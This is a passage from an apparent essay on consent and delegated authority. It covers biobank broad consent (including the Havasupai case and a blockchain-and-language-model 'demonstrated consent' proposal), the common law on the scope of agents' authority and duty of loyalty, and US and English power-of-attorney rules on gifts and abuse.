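Others defend a single general consent with fewer limits. David Wendler argued in 2006 that most people in surveys want to decide whether researchers may use their samples but are content to let an ethics committee choose the studies. This may be a good reason to trust a committee that has earned the public's confidence. If the consent has no limits, however, the committee can reject a study because it is dangerous or worthless, but not because it falls outside what the donors agreed to.

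### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in and around the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. According to The Scientist's *Not-So-Informed Consent*, researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood in 1990 from members of the tribe, who thought they were taking part in a diabetes study. But the consent form described much broader research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders.

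Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. In 2003 a tribe member learned about the other uses at a student's presentation at the university, and the tribe and some of its members later sued. An Arizona appeals court allowed the case to continue in 2008. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members and to return the remaining samples. No court decided whether the donors' consent had covered the research.

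The answer probably differs between the studies. Schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder, so the form's wording covered it. But if the researchers had spoken to donors mainly about diabetes, those conversations would also count as evidence under Dougherty's evidential account, and the evidence for permission would be much weaker. Ancient migration is not a disorder, so the migration research fell outside even the written consent.

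Critics often cite the dispute as an argument against broad consent, but the donors lacked most of the safeguards that defenders of broad consent recommend. A separate check on scope should have stopped the migration research. The tribe would have learned about the other studies from annual reports, years before one of its members heard of them by chance. Tiered consent might have let donors exclude research on mental illness, but probably not research on migration, because nobody would have thought to offer that category in a project about disease.

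Even if every donor had given perfect consent, findings about inbreeding or ancestry would still have affected members of the tribe who gave no blood. As with Ana's sister and the piano, donors cannot waive other people's complaints. The review of H3Africa forms likewise lists stigma and the exploitation of whole communities among the risks of broad consent in Africa. Unlike a consent form, a tribal council or community board can speak for people who were never donors.

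### What donors say they would accept

The best evidence on whether the consent model affects willingness to donate comes from an experiment by Saskia Sanderson and colleagues, *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (2017). They randomly assigned patients of 11 American healthcare systems to read about one of three biobanks: one with tiered consent, one with broad consent and controlled data sharing, or one with broad consent and open data sharing. After weighting to reflect the population, 66% of the 13,000 respondents said they would take part, and willingness did not differ between the three versions. However, only about 16% of those eligible completed the survey, and people who answer researchers' questionnaires may be unusually willing to help researchers.

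Surveys that ask people which model they support give less favourable results for broad consent. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* reports a survey about donating cells to grow brain organoids, which are small laboratory models of the brain. Only 15% of respondents supported broad consent, and 52% either supported it or answered "it depends". The article also cites another Japanese survey in which 23.9% preferred broad consent, and earlier findings that support in different countries ranges from about 35% to 80%.

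These results are compatible, because people may accept a form of consent they would not have chosen. A donor who wants to help medical research may tick a broad consent box if the only alternative is not to take part. The kind of research probably also matters, since brain organoids raise questions that most blood samples do not. The patients in the German study *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* had rheumatic diseases and were considering the use of medical data. They could answer yes or no to each of eight items, so their "broad" consent included some of the choice that tiered consent offers.

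Ikhane and colleagues interviewed or held discussions with 31 people about samples donated years earlier to HapMap, an international project that catalogued common human genetic differences. The participants were six members of a community advisory board, twenty other community members and five bioethicists. They generally thought that the old consent still counted but would not last for ever. One board member argued against seeking new consent because many of the original donors could no longer be found. Some of the researchers had worked with this community for years, so participants may have been reluctant to tell them that the original consent was no longer enough.

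These surveys are most useful for showing a biobank which kinds of research its donors are likely to disagree about, and therefore which kinds it should exclude or ask about separately. They cannot show that broad consent is valid, because a majority cannot consent for the minority.

### Demonstrated consent

Barnes and colleagues propose "demonstrated consent", which gives donors detailed information without asking them to make constant decisions. A donor begins with broad consent, which she can narrow. The biobank links her sample to a unique digital token on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The token records her preferences and every past or planned use of the sample. When researchers request the sample, software checks whether the proposed use fits her preferences. She can look at the record at any time and use a large language model to get plain-language explanations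 of the studies and answers to her questions. She can also change her preferences or withdraw.

The article adds a fourth criterion to the three from Mikkelsen and colleagues: a consent system should balance individual autonomy against society's interest in medical progress and the demands of justice. The article included no working prototype, although some of its authors were trying to build one. Its listed affiliations include a company, AminoChain.

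The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the proposal with a series of replies in 2025. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the system needs a blockchain. A blockchain's main advantage is that people can check the record for themselves, but Barnes and colleagues suggest a private one, run by a service provider, that donors would see only through the language model. Alexiou and colleagues argue that an ordinary database might then work just as well. They suggest letting donors inspect the underlying record directly and making the language model optional, since its explanations could contain errors.

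Two of those critics had helped build a similar system. *Dwarna* (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) describes an online portal for the Malta Biobank that stores donors' changes of consent on a blockchain. A permanent record seems to conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure, and the design includes a proposed solution.

In another reply, Benjamin Bartlett and co-authors argue that, within a single biobank, demonstrated consent is essentially an extension of dynamic consent. They also see a problem in tailoring explanations to each donor. If the language model explains the same study to one person with a metaphor and to another with a case history, they may agree to different things. On Millum and Bromwich's account, what a donor permits depends on the understanding she shares with the recipient, so the biobank would need to know which explanation each donor received. It could keep transcripts,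 but someone would have to compare thousands of them. It would be simpler to show everyone the same short statement of the limits and let donors ask the model questions about it.

The automatic check can easily identify donors who have excluded commercial research, but deciding whether a partly commercial study counts as commercial requires judgement. The proposal would speed up clear cases and leave the difficult ones to the committee.

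### How much depends on consent, and how much on the committee?

Under specific consent, the ethics committee removes unacceptable studies and the donor then decides about the rest. Under broad consent, the donor first decides whether the biobank may use her sample and for what general purpose. Unless she withdraws, the committee then decides almost everything else, including whether each study may use the sample.

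The committee has two jobs that are easy to confuse. It applies the donors' decision when it checks whether a study falls within their consent, but it makes its own when it judges whether the study is safe, useful or fair. Only the consent check clearly protects donors' autonomy, which Steinberg's conditions require.

American law prioritizes the scope check but reduces the rest of the review. Philosophers usually defend broad consent by arguing that strong oversight makes up for the missing details, but under the Common Rule, a researcher with broad consent can avoid a full review. This is reasonable for routine studies of stored blood, where the main danger is a data leak. It is less adequate for research that could embarrass a community or offend many donors, because a board that checks only scope and privacy does not have to consider either problem.

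Broad consent can justify unplanned uses if the donor knows she is leaving later decisions to others, the form sets limits that a committee can apply, and she can find out how her tissue and data are being used in time to withdraw. As the limits become vaguer, the justification for each study depends less on her consent and more on the committee's judgement. A donor who gives blanket consent has agreed to take part in research, but the justification for any particular study depends almost entirely on the judgement of the people who approved it.

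## How far does an agent's authority reach beyond its instructions?

A biobank can send each new study to a committee, but an estate agent or solicitor often must decide alone whether to take a step the client never mentioned. Clients can rarely list every step in advance, as Sitkoff (2013) notes in discussing the costs of acting through other people. The common law therefore gives human agents some authority beyond their instructions and limits how they use it by imposing a duty of loyalty.

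### What the agent reasonably believes

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to act that way, and his belief accords with what she has conveyed to him by words or conduct. He lacks actual authority if he privately doubts that she wants a step, however plausible it would look to others, or if his belief is sincere but unreasonable. A wish she never conveyed to him gives him no authority, even if he guesses it correctly.

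But the agent's reasonable belief can be mistaken, and then the agent has actual authority to do something the principal did not want. Dougherty's evidential account of consent allows for the same kind of mistake.

Section 2.02 explains which beliefs are reasonable. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives its three parts in full. In substance they are:

1. The agent has authority for acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how he reasonably understands her words and objectives when he decides how to act.
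2. His reading of her words is reasonable if it follows any special meaning that he knows she gives them. If he knows of none, he must read them as a reasonable person in his position would, considering the context, the circumstances he has notice of and his fiduciary duty to her.
3. His understanding of her objectives is reasonable if it fits what she has conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which she appointed him.

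In law, an agent has express authority to do what the principal directed, and implied authority to do what is necessary or incidental to it. Someone who asks a mechanic to repair her brakes need not authorise him to use a half-inch socket. He may order parts, but he may not set up a laboratory on her behalf to develop better brakes. An agent who agrees to drive a package across the country may, on the principal's behalf, buy the fuel needed for the trip but not sell a house. Incidental acts are those that ordinarily accompany a task, so an auctioneer hired to sell a man's figurines may accept bids for them.

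These examples are easy because the steps are either trivial or absurd. Suppose the driver's engine fails halfway and the repair costs more than the package is worth. The repair may be necessary for the delivery, but a loyal agent would see that the principal probably does not want to pay for it, and would call her. Section 2.02 has no price limit or list of forbidden steps, so the context and the duty of loyalty have to exclude steps like this repair from the agent's authority.

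An agent also cannot expand his authority by describing the objective too broadly. The owner is selling the figurines because his wife is tired of the clutter. Under the third part of § 2.02, the auctioneer still may not sell the bookcases to make the house tidier, since nobody would reasonably infer from an instruction to sell figurines that the owner wanted to part with his furniture. Implied authority is therefore narrower than a power to do whatever would benefit the principal.

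The agent must also judge what the principal wants at the time he acts, which may differ from what she wanted when she appointed him. Suppose a client hires a relocation agent because she has a new job abroad, and he then learns that the employer has withdrawn the offer. Under § 3.09, his authority ends once he should reasonably conclude that she would no longer agree to his acting for her. He may not sign a lease the next morning just because she has not told him to stop.

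### Arbitration clauses in admission papers

An agent's authority to sign a document does not always extend to everything in it. Open Casebook gives the example of a collector who hires an agent to buy first editions of gaming books. The seller, who bullied the collector at school, slips a clause into the contract that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. The agent has authority to sign a contract for the books, but no reasonable person would think the collector had authorised him to give up a trial over something unrelated.

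A court applied the same reasoning in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.* (2018). A lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to sign it. Planning someone's taxes and estate does not require deciding how she will settle disputes with a hospital, and handling other important matters for her did not extend the lawyer's authority to this one.

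Relatives who help with someone's affairs face a similar limit. Osborn Maledon's *Escareno v. Kindred Nursing Centers West LLC* (2016), a law firm's summary of an Arizona appeal, concerns a son who signed an arbitration agreement when his mother, who had dementia, entered an assisted-living facility. He had paid her bills from her account, taken her to appointments and completed her medical paperwork. The facility argued that he had authority because he regularly acted for her. The court disagreed, because his help did not show that she had agreed to make him her agent, and she may not have had the capacity to do so. Even if she had agreed, these tasks did not show that she had given him authority to sign the arbitration agreement.

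A California appeal summarised by Justia gives a more practical reason. The arbitration clause in a care home's contract had its own signature line, and the resident could have moved in without accepting it, so the court treated it as essentially a separate agreement. If the home had required arbitration for admission, a person with authority to arrange the resident's admission would have had a better argument that signing was necessary.

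### Consent that waits in the background

When an agent stays within his authority, the principal has in one sense consented to each transaction he makes, though she may never have heard of it. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), the Restatement's lead drafter, describes this as advance consent that continues to "lurk" while the agent negotiates. In DeMott's example, an owner consigns a painting to an auction house with a low reserve, the minimum price she will accept. If she later decides that the reserve was too low, a sale above it still binds her, even if she did not know the buyer, price or date beforehand.

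DeMott distinguishes this standing consent from the consent that an agent needs before acting disloyally. An agent may not take a benefit from a third party through his position, deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for his own purposes. Section 8.06 of the Restatement lets her permit such conduct, on these conditions:

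- in obtaining her consent, the agent acts in good faith and deals fairly with her;
- he discloses every material fact that he knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she has indicated that she already knows it or does not wish to;
- her consent concerns a specific act, or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

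Suppose a human relocation agent hires a van for Ana and the van firm pays him £150 for the booking. Her instruction to "organise my move" authorises him to hire the van but not to take the payment, even if the van was the cheapest available. He could get her consent by telling her that two local firms pay him such commissions and asking whether she objects. A clause allowing him "to profit from the move in any way" would not name any type of act that she could assess.

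In the terms of research ethics, under § 8.06 a principal can give specific consent or a fairly narrow form of broad consent to disloyalty, but not blanket consent. She does not have to approve every commission separately, but she must know enough about the kind of conflict to see what she is risking. The law is less strict about the standing consent that authorises ordinary transactions.

DeMott defends the difference by comparing disloyalty with deliberate injury. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as assault, someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off. Likewise, a principal who consents to one breach of loyalty has not consented to a different one. Principals usually expect loyalty and are vulnerable without it, and they see its absence as a betrayal, not merely as poor performance.

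The principal must also have actually consented. An agent cannot defend a secret commission by showing that the principal would have agreed if asked, that a reasonable person would have agreed, or that the principal made money from the deal. DeMott argues that allowing these defences would tempt agents to act disloyally in the hope of a result they could later present as good for the principal. Such defences would also replace the principal's own decision with what an imaginary reasonable principal would decide.

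DeMott sees a parallel in American company law. In *Seinfeld v. Slager* (2012), shareholders had approved a plan that let directors award themselves shares, with no meaningful limit on the amount. The court held that this approval did not entitle the awards to the deference business decisions normally receive, so the directors had to prove the awards were entirely fair.

A principal's consent can be implied. In *Gentieu v. Tony Stone/Images Chicago*, a photographer who specialised in babies complained that her agency had also sought baby pictures from her competitors. The court held that she had impliedly consented, because she knew how the agency operated and such agencies exist to offer customers a choice. Courts are less ready to infer consent when the conflict is sharper. In *Rivkin v. Century 21 Teran Realty* (2008), the court allowed different employees of one property firm to represent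 rival bidders for a home. But an individual employee could represent both only if each bidder knew about the other and consented, because one person cannot negotiate the best price for two people who want the same house.

### Contracts that narrow the duty of loyalty

The parties can avoid § 8.06 altogether by agreeing that some acts fall outside the agency. DeMott illustrates this with *Kohler v. Leslie Hindman, Inc.*, in which the owners of a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau sent it to auction. A collector doubted the attribution, and the auction house secretly agreed that he could return the painting if an expert later rejected the attribution. He bought the painting and returned it after an expert did so. If the owners had known about the deal, they might have withdrawn the painting from the auction and avoided the damage to its reputation.

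The owners lost because their contract let the auction house cancel a sale at its "sole discretion" if it decided that the sale had exposed the house or the owners to liability over authenticity. The court inferred that the house could also promise in advance to cancel. The house had to act in good faith, but it did not owe the owners a duty of loyalty or disclosure in this matter.

This weakens the protection that DeMott describes. A principal who signs a broad consent to disloyalty can later object that nobody told her the material facts, but one who signs a broad definition of the agent's role may not be able to. But DeMott writes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a clause denying that someone is a fiduciary has no effect if he undertakes to represent another person and act under her control. The contract can exclude particular matters from the duty of loyalty, but it cannot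 remove the duty entirely while keeping the agency.

### Apparent authority

Suppose a shop owner introduces her manager to a supplier as the person who does her buying, and privately tells him not to spend more than £1,000 without asking. He orders goods for £3,000. He has no actual authority for the order, because he knows that she does not want it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the owner must still pay if the supplier reasonably believed that he had authority and that belief is traceable to something she said or did. She can claim her loss from the manager, since an agent has a duty to stay within his actual authority.

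Apparent authority protects the supplier, who could not have known about the private limit. It requires only that the owner gave the impression that she consented to the order, whether or not she did. In Bolinger's argument about the flatmate who borrows a car, too, the person who caused the misunderstanding bears the consequences.

Because the impression has to come from the principal, an agent cannot create apparent authority by announcing that he has it. In *Kinder v. Capistrano Beach Care Center*, a California trial court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement when the only evidence of the signers' authority was their own word. The agent's profession may not be enough either. The California Supreme Court held in *Blanton v. Womancare* (1985) that hiring a lawyer to conduct a lawsuit does not by itself give him apparent authority to commit the client to arbitration, because a client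 who has chosen to go to court has a right to decide whether to arbitrate instead.

A principal may be liable even if she never suggested that someone had authority to act for her. Under § 2.05 of the Restatement, she may be liable to a person who was harmed by relying on a supposed agent if she carelessly caused the mistaken belief in the agent's authority, or knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

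A private list of permitted acts also has less effect on outsiders than the principal may hope. DeMott describes a title insurer, a company that insures buyers of land against defects in ownership. Its contract with a local firm limited the firm to the acts expressly named. The firm gave illegal gifts to property middlemen, as was common in the trade, to win business for the insurer. In *Chicago Title Insurance Co. v. Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner* (2013), the court held the insurer responsible. It reasoned that the insurer had impliedly authorised the customary means of getting business when it authorised the firm to seek it, despite the contract's restriction.

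### Ratification and silence

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then binds her as if she had authorised it beforehand. Unlike apparent authority, ratification rests on her consent. This consent is better informed than any she could have given in advance, because the act has already happened and ratification requires her to know the material facts about it.

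The shop owner can ratify by conduct as well as words. If she learns about the £3,000 order and sells the goods, she has probably ratified it. But if she sells them without knowing that the manager exceeded his limit, DeMott's account implies that she has not ratified the order, even if she benefited or would have approved had she known.

An owner's silence can expand a manager's authority for later acts. If the manager exceeds his limit twice and the owner sees the invoices without objecting, he may reasonably conclude that she no longer insists on the limit. He then has actual authority to exceed it on the next order, though the earlier orders still require ratification. An owner who wants to keep the limit therefore has to object when she sees it broken.

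### Changing the instructions

A principal can give new instructions while the agent works, and the agent must follow them if they are lawful. She can also revoke his authority, even if she promised not to and has to pay damages for breaking the contract. There are exceptions, such as a power she has given a lender as security. Her rights to instruct and to revoke both rest on the idea that agency requires her continuing consent. DeMott notes that agency law protects changes of mind more than many other areas of law do.

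Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and it cannot undo a contract he has already made with someone else. Apparent authority may also survive revocation. If the shop owner dismisses her manager but does not tell the supplier, the manager may still be able to bind her to another order, because the supplier has no reason to know that she has withdrawn her consent.

A service may not count as agency if the customer has no power to intervene. In *Johnson v. Priceline.com* (2013), customers had named a price for a hotel room, and Priceline had kept the difference when it found one for less. They argued that Priceline was their agent and should have told them it was keeping the difference. The court held that Priceline was not their agent, partly because customers had no control over the booking once they had submitted a bid. The process was almost instantaneous, so they had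 no time to give further instructions.

### Whose judgement decides?

One could object that § 2.02 lets the agent's judgement replace the principal's will. If the principal gives a vague instruction, the agent decides what it reasonably means, and his decision binds her even if she meant something else. When several readings are reasonable, he in effect chooses between them.

DeMott replies that an agent is an extension of the principal, not a substitute for her. Some fiduciaries, such as trustees, must do what is best for the people they serve. An agent must instead interpret his instructions as he reasonably believes the principal would want at the time. If he knows that she uses a word in an odd way, he must follow her usage over the ordinary one. If he thinks her plan is unwise, he may tell her so, but he has no authority to carry out a better one of his own. His authority ends once he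 has notice of her death, because he no longer has a principal to extend.

This is a good answer to the objection that the agent may follow his own preferences. It also explains how DeMott can reject hypothetical consent to disloyalty while asking agents to consider what the principal would wish. The agent considers the principal's wishes to interpret an instruction she has given, and an agent who takes a secret commission has no such instruction to interpret.

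But under this reply the agent still has to judge what the principal would wish, and even close relatives often misjudge what a patient would choose. Agents in business usually face easier questions, and most can ask the principal. Her control over the agent is therefore the stronger part of DeMott's case, but it protects her only if she hears about a doubtful step before he takes it. The faster he works or the less he reports, the more she depends on his reading of her instructions.

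The principal loses all control over the agent if she loses the capacity to make decisions. By default, his authority ends once he has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable. Under § 3.08, she can provide in advance, in writing, that his authority will continue after she can no longer correct him.

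## What does a general power of attorney leave out?

Under a durable power of attorney, an agent's authority remains in force after the principal loses capacity. If the document's wording is too narrow, a court may have to appoint a guardian to handle whatever it omits, which usually costs more and intrudes more on the principal's life. But Whitton (2007) points out in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* that broader authority also gives an agent more opportunity for abuse.

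Many American states handle this problem with versions of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), which drafts model legislation for states to adopt, produced the Act, with Whitton as reporter. The Act governs property and money, and leaves medical decisions to the law on health-care proxies.

### A very wide grant in one sentence

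Under § 201(c), a principal can give her agent authority "to do all acts that a principal could do", which includes the powers described in thirteen sections of the Act, §§ 204 to 216. These sections cover land, belongings, shares, commodity futures, bank accounts, businesses, insurance, trusts and inheritances, lawsuits, family living costs, government benefits, pensions and taxes. Each section lists many powers. For example, § 204 allows the agent to buy, lease, mortgage or sell a home. The agent's authority also extends to property that the principal acquires later.

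Section 203 adds incidental powers for every subject. The agent may make and cancel contracts, settle claims, hire lawyers and accountants, read the principal's post and email, and do any other lawful act connected with the subject. Without Section 203, the agent would have to rely on implied authority for many of these steps, and a bank might dispute whether a step was necessary.

Suppose Ana lived in Utah, where the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) sets the same rule, and gave her brother a power of attorney containing only that sentence. He could hire the van, end her broadband contract, hire a lawyer to check the twelve-month lease, sign it and sell her piano. But he could not give the piano to a charity or pass his own authority to a friend.

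### Acts the principal must name

The brother cannot give the piano away because of § 201(a), which lists acts that an agent may do only if the document expressly grants the authority:

- create, change or end a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass a joint owner's share to the other owners when she dies;
- create or change a beneficiary designation, which determines who receives her life insurance, for example;
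- delegate the agent's authority;
- waive her right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, a pension that continues for the survivor of a couple;
- exercise powers that she holds for other people, as a trustee does, if she is free to delegate them;
- disclaim property, such as an inheritance (states may omit this one).

The Act requires words that name these types of act because its drafters thought they put the principal's property and estate plans at particular risk. A principal who writes "everything I could do myself" has therefore not authorised gifts, even if she meant to, although any of the three philosophical accounts of consent could have counted them as permitted. As a result, some agents will lack authority their principals wanted them to have, but fewer will have authority their principals never considered.

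The list of excluded acts does not include every act that could ruin the principal. An agent with only general authority can still mortgage her house or trade in commodity futures. The Act may treat gifts and changes of beneficiary differently because a sale or a loan normally brings the principal something in return, whereas a gift does not, and a change of beneficiary may go unnoticed until she is dead. To protect her from bad bargains, the Act relies on the agent's duties.

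States used to disagree about whether a general power of attorney let an agent make gifts. Some courts inferred this authority in tax cases where the government argued that an agent's unauthorised gifts were revocable and so still part of a dead principal's taxable estate. Whitton cites statutes in Alabama, Tennessee and Virginia that went further and treated a general grant of authority as including gifts. Alabama and Virginia had adopted the uniform Act by 2013 (Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, 2013). Including gifts by default had an advantage, because gifts can reduce estate tax or help someone qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with little money. A principal who leaves out authority for gifts may lose these benefits.

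### Limits on gifts and on benefits to the agent

An agent with express authority to make gifts still faces limits unless the document changes them. Under § 217, he may give each recipient no more per year than the federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026, or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift for tax purposes. He must follow the principal's objectives if he knows them. Otherwise he must consider her best interest, including her future needs and her history of giving.

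The cap applies to each recipient, and the number of recipients is unlimited, so an agent could give ten relatives a total of $190,000 a year if the gifts fitted the principal's objectives. The cap does not apply to family maintenance under § 213, which lets an agent with general authority pay for expenses such as housing and university for people the principal has customarily supported.

Under section 201(b), unless the document says otherwise, an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant may not use his authority to give an interest in her property to himself or to anyone he has a legal duty to support. As agent, Ana's brother could not give himself the piano, even if she had authorised gifts. Her daughter would not face this restriction.

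The drafters exempted close family so that, for example, a husband with authority to make gifts could continue the couple's annual presents to their family. But *Powers of attorney and financial abuse of older people in Australia*, from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, describes helpline data from two states in which the person responsible for financial abuse was usually a son or daughter. Parents may appoint their children more often than anyone else, so the data do not show that children are less honest than other agents. Still, the exemption means that § 201(b) gives no protection in what may be the most common type of case.

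### Duties that no wording can remove

However wide the grant, § 114(a) imposes three duties that the document cannot remove:

1. The agent must act in accordance with the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise in her best interest.
2. He must act in good faith, which the Act defines as honesty.
3. He must stay within the authority that the document grants.

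Unless the document says otherwise, the agent also has duties under Section 114(b), including to act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest, take reasonable care and keep records. The principal may excuse the agent from liability for a breach of duty, but not for one committed dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to her interests.

The principal can alter the duty of loyalty, which may seem odd given how narrowly the Restatement lets principals consent to disloyalty. The drafters had family agents in mind, many of whom own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. They also mention a principal who wants to invest in her agent's business to help his family. A strict duty of loyalty might prevent him from doing what she wants.

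An agent's duty to follow the principal's known expectations covers actions that nobody could list in advance. Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, imagines Douglas, who appoints his wife as his agent and wants her to have unlimited authority to make gifts and change beneficiaries. The couple have helped their three children in different ways, including a deposit on a house, law school fees and legal bills after a drink-driving offence, and they adjust the children's inheritances to compensate. Listing every future adjustment would be impractical and might stop his wife from responding to new needs. She can manage without a list because she has made these decisions with him for years.

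Douglas also names his eldest son as successor in case his wife cannot act. The son does not know what his siblings have received, and he and his brother are rivals. Unless the document provides otherwise, § 111(b) would give him all of his mother's authority, but he would not have her knowledge of what Douglas wants. Where he did not know his father's wishes, he would have to judge his father's best interest, and he might be biased without realizing it. Douglas therefore needs to give his son narrower authority, or at least tell him what he expects.

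Enforcing the duties also depends on someone noticing a breach. An agent need not show his records unless a court, the principal, her guardian or one of a few other people asks for them. If she has lost capacity, § 116 lets a wider group, including relatives, carers and anyone else with a sufficient interest in her welfare, ask a court to review his conduct. An isolated principal may have nobody who would ask.

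### Who pays if the document is forged or the agent exceeds it?

Suppose a fraudster forges Ana's signature on a power of attorney, adds a false notary's certificate and withdraws her savings. Under § 119, a bank that accepts the document in good faith, without actual knowledge of the forgery, may treat the signature as genuine. The same protection applies if the document is genuine but the agent exceeds his authority and the bank doesn't know it. The drafters' comment acknowledges that this puts the risk of an invalid document on the principal rather than on whoever accepts it.

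This goes further than apparent authority, because a person whose signature was forged may have done nothing to mislead the bank. Her consent therefore cannot explain why she should bear the loss. The drafters justify the rule on practical grounds, because a power of attorney that banks refuse is useless to an incapacitated principal. In a national survey of lawyers, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept powers of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Act therefore penalises unreasonable refusals and, in exchange, does not require banks to investigate agents. A bank may still refuse if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid, or if it reports suspected abuse to the authorities.

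The principal can sue a dishonest agent to restore her property to its former value. The Uniform Law Commission's *Why Your State Should Adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) presents the agent's sole liability for his fraud as an advantage. But the Alabama Lawyer article *Preventing Power of Attorney Abuse* (2014) warns that civil courts rarely hold abusive agents fully to account, because victims may lack the capacity or money to sue.

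### How common is abuse?

Nobody has a reliable figure for abuse of powers of attorney in the United States. Keilitz and her co-authors reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts for the National Center for State Courts, and found that attempts to measure this abuse had failed. Most criminal justice agencies did not record it separately from other financial crimes.

The most detailed American figures on misuse by agents come from lawyers. *Survey Results*, which David English published with Kimberly Wolff in 1996, covers an American Bar Association survey of 2,242 probate and trust lawyers, of whom 854 replied. Forty per cent of the respondents knew of at least one case of misuse. Sixty-two per cent thought that agents had misused at most 1% of the powers the lawyers had drafted or knew of, and 91% thought at most 5%. The harm could be severe, since cases in which agents transferred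 assets involved half of the principal's assets on average. In a survey reported in 2002, 53% of lawyers had encountered fewer than five incidents.

These figures probably understate the problem. Lawyers mostly know about documents that lawyers drafted, and many respondents in the first survey thought misuse was worse among people who bought a form from a stationery shop. Victims also often don't report abuse. But some respondents based their estimates on hearsay or press reports.

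Other sources cover elder financial abuse more broadly and don't isolate powers of attorney. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a 2019 government analysis in which 7% of reported cases of elder financial exploitation involved a fiduciary, a category that includes trustees and financial professionals. Average losses in those cases were more than two and a half times the general average. In Australia, financial abuse was the most common kind of elder abuse in the helpline data. But a later national study, cited by ANZ (2022), found that about 2% of older people had experienced financial abuse, while nearly 15% had experienced elder abuse of any kind. People who call a helpline are evidently not typical of all victims.

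### Do express-grant rules reduce abuse?

None of these surveys compared states that had express-grant rules with states that did not, so they cannot show whether the rules reduce abuse. Any effect is probably modest, for two reasons. First, Whitton observes that an exploitative transaction is usually within the agent's actual authority. For example, a principal may authorise gifts so that her son can continue giving equal amounts to all her grandchildren, but once she is incapacitated he favours his own children. Second, refusing authority for gifts doesn't physically prevent theft, since an agent with access to the principal's bank account can still withdraw cash and keep it.

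The rule should be more useful against honest mistakes and disputes. Keilitz and her co-authors report that many allegations arise because the document does not make clear whether the agent may make gifts. Under an express-grant rule, the agent may make them only if the document expressly authorizes it. A bank clerk who reads the document can also see when the agent lacks authority for a proposed gift.

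In the 1996 survey, 95% of lawyers said that abuse happened because the principal had chosen the wrong agent, and had little to do with the statute or procedure. While 40% knew of abuse by agents, 39% knew of abuse by court-appointed guardians, even though courts regulate guardians. This suggests that formal supervision does not guarantee honesty, but the comparison is rough because guardians look after people who already lack capacity.

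### What if people initial every box?

The Act's standard form has a single box for all thirteen general subjects, but the principal must separately initial each express-grant act she wants, below a warning that these acts could significantly reduce her property. Critics can reasonably object that someone who initials one line without thinking will do the same with eight. Free forms also let people avoid a lawyer who might have explained the choices. *Notices on Powers of Attorney*, by the form publisher WillMaker, discusses statutory warnings in general and admits that "nobody knows if these warnings are effective".

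The design of the form can still affect which powers a principal grants. According to the law-firm article *New Statutory Durable Power of Attorney Form*, Texans crossed out the powers they did not want to give until 2014, and since then they have had to initial the ones they do. Signing the form without marking it, as a careless principal might, used to grant every power listed and now grants none of them.

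Requiring more work from the principal can also cause problems. New York once required a separate document, the statutory gifts rider, for larger gifts. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Should Revise Current Power of Attorney Form* (2016) reports that a working group called the state's power of attorney form "too complex and prone to improper execution", and that the group's chair had clients whose modified forms were longer than their wills. A principal who makes a mistake on such a form may not discover it until she can no longer sign another.

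Initials are weak evidence of understanding, as the objection says, and weak evidence of a free choice if the future agent is standing beside the principal and telling her where to sign. Several experts told Keilitz and her co-authors that duress and undue influence were more widespread than fraudulent documents. But a principal who initials everything is still protected by the cap on gifts, the limit on self-benefit and the three unwaivable duties. She is most exposed if she authorises changes of beneficiary, because the Act sets no default cap on those and the limit on self-benefit does not apply to agents who are her children.

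### The English alternative

English law avoids the problem of careless initials by giving the principal less choice. Lasting powers of attorney replaced an older type in 2007, according to a Society of Conservative Lawyers paper on reforming them. Section 12 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets the holder of a lasting power over property make two kinds of gift. He may give presents to the principal's relatives and friends, including himself, on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and he may give to charities that she supported or might have been expected to support. The value of each gift must be reasonable in the circumstances, particularly given the size of her estate.

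The principal can tighten these limits in the document but cannot relax them. For a larger gift, the agent needs approval from the Court of Protection, which deals with the affairs of people who lack capacity.

Under this rule, Ana's brother might be able to give her piano to a charity she had long supported, even if the document did not mention gifts. The English default fits ordinary family life better than the American one, under which an agent without express authority may not be allowed to keep giving the birthday presents the principal used to give. But an English principal cannot authorise large gifts in advance, even if she has thought about them carefully. The English limit is therefore safer for someone who signs without advice, while the American rule is better for someone like Douglas, who has discussed his plans with a lawyer and knows why he wants his wife to have unusual powers.

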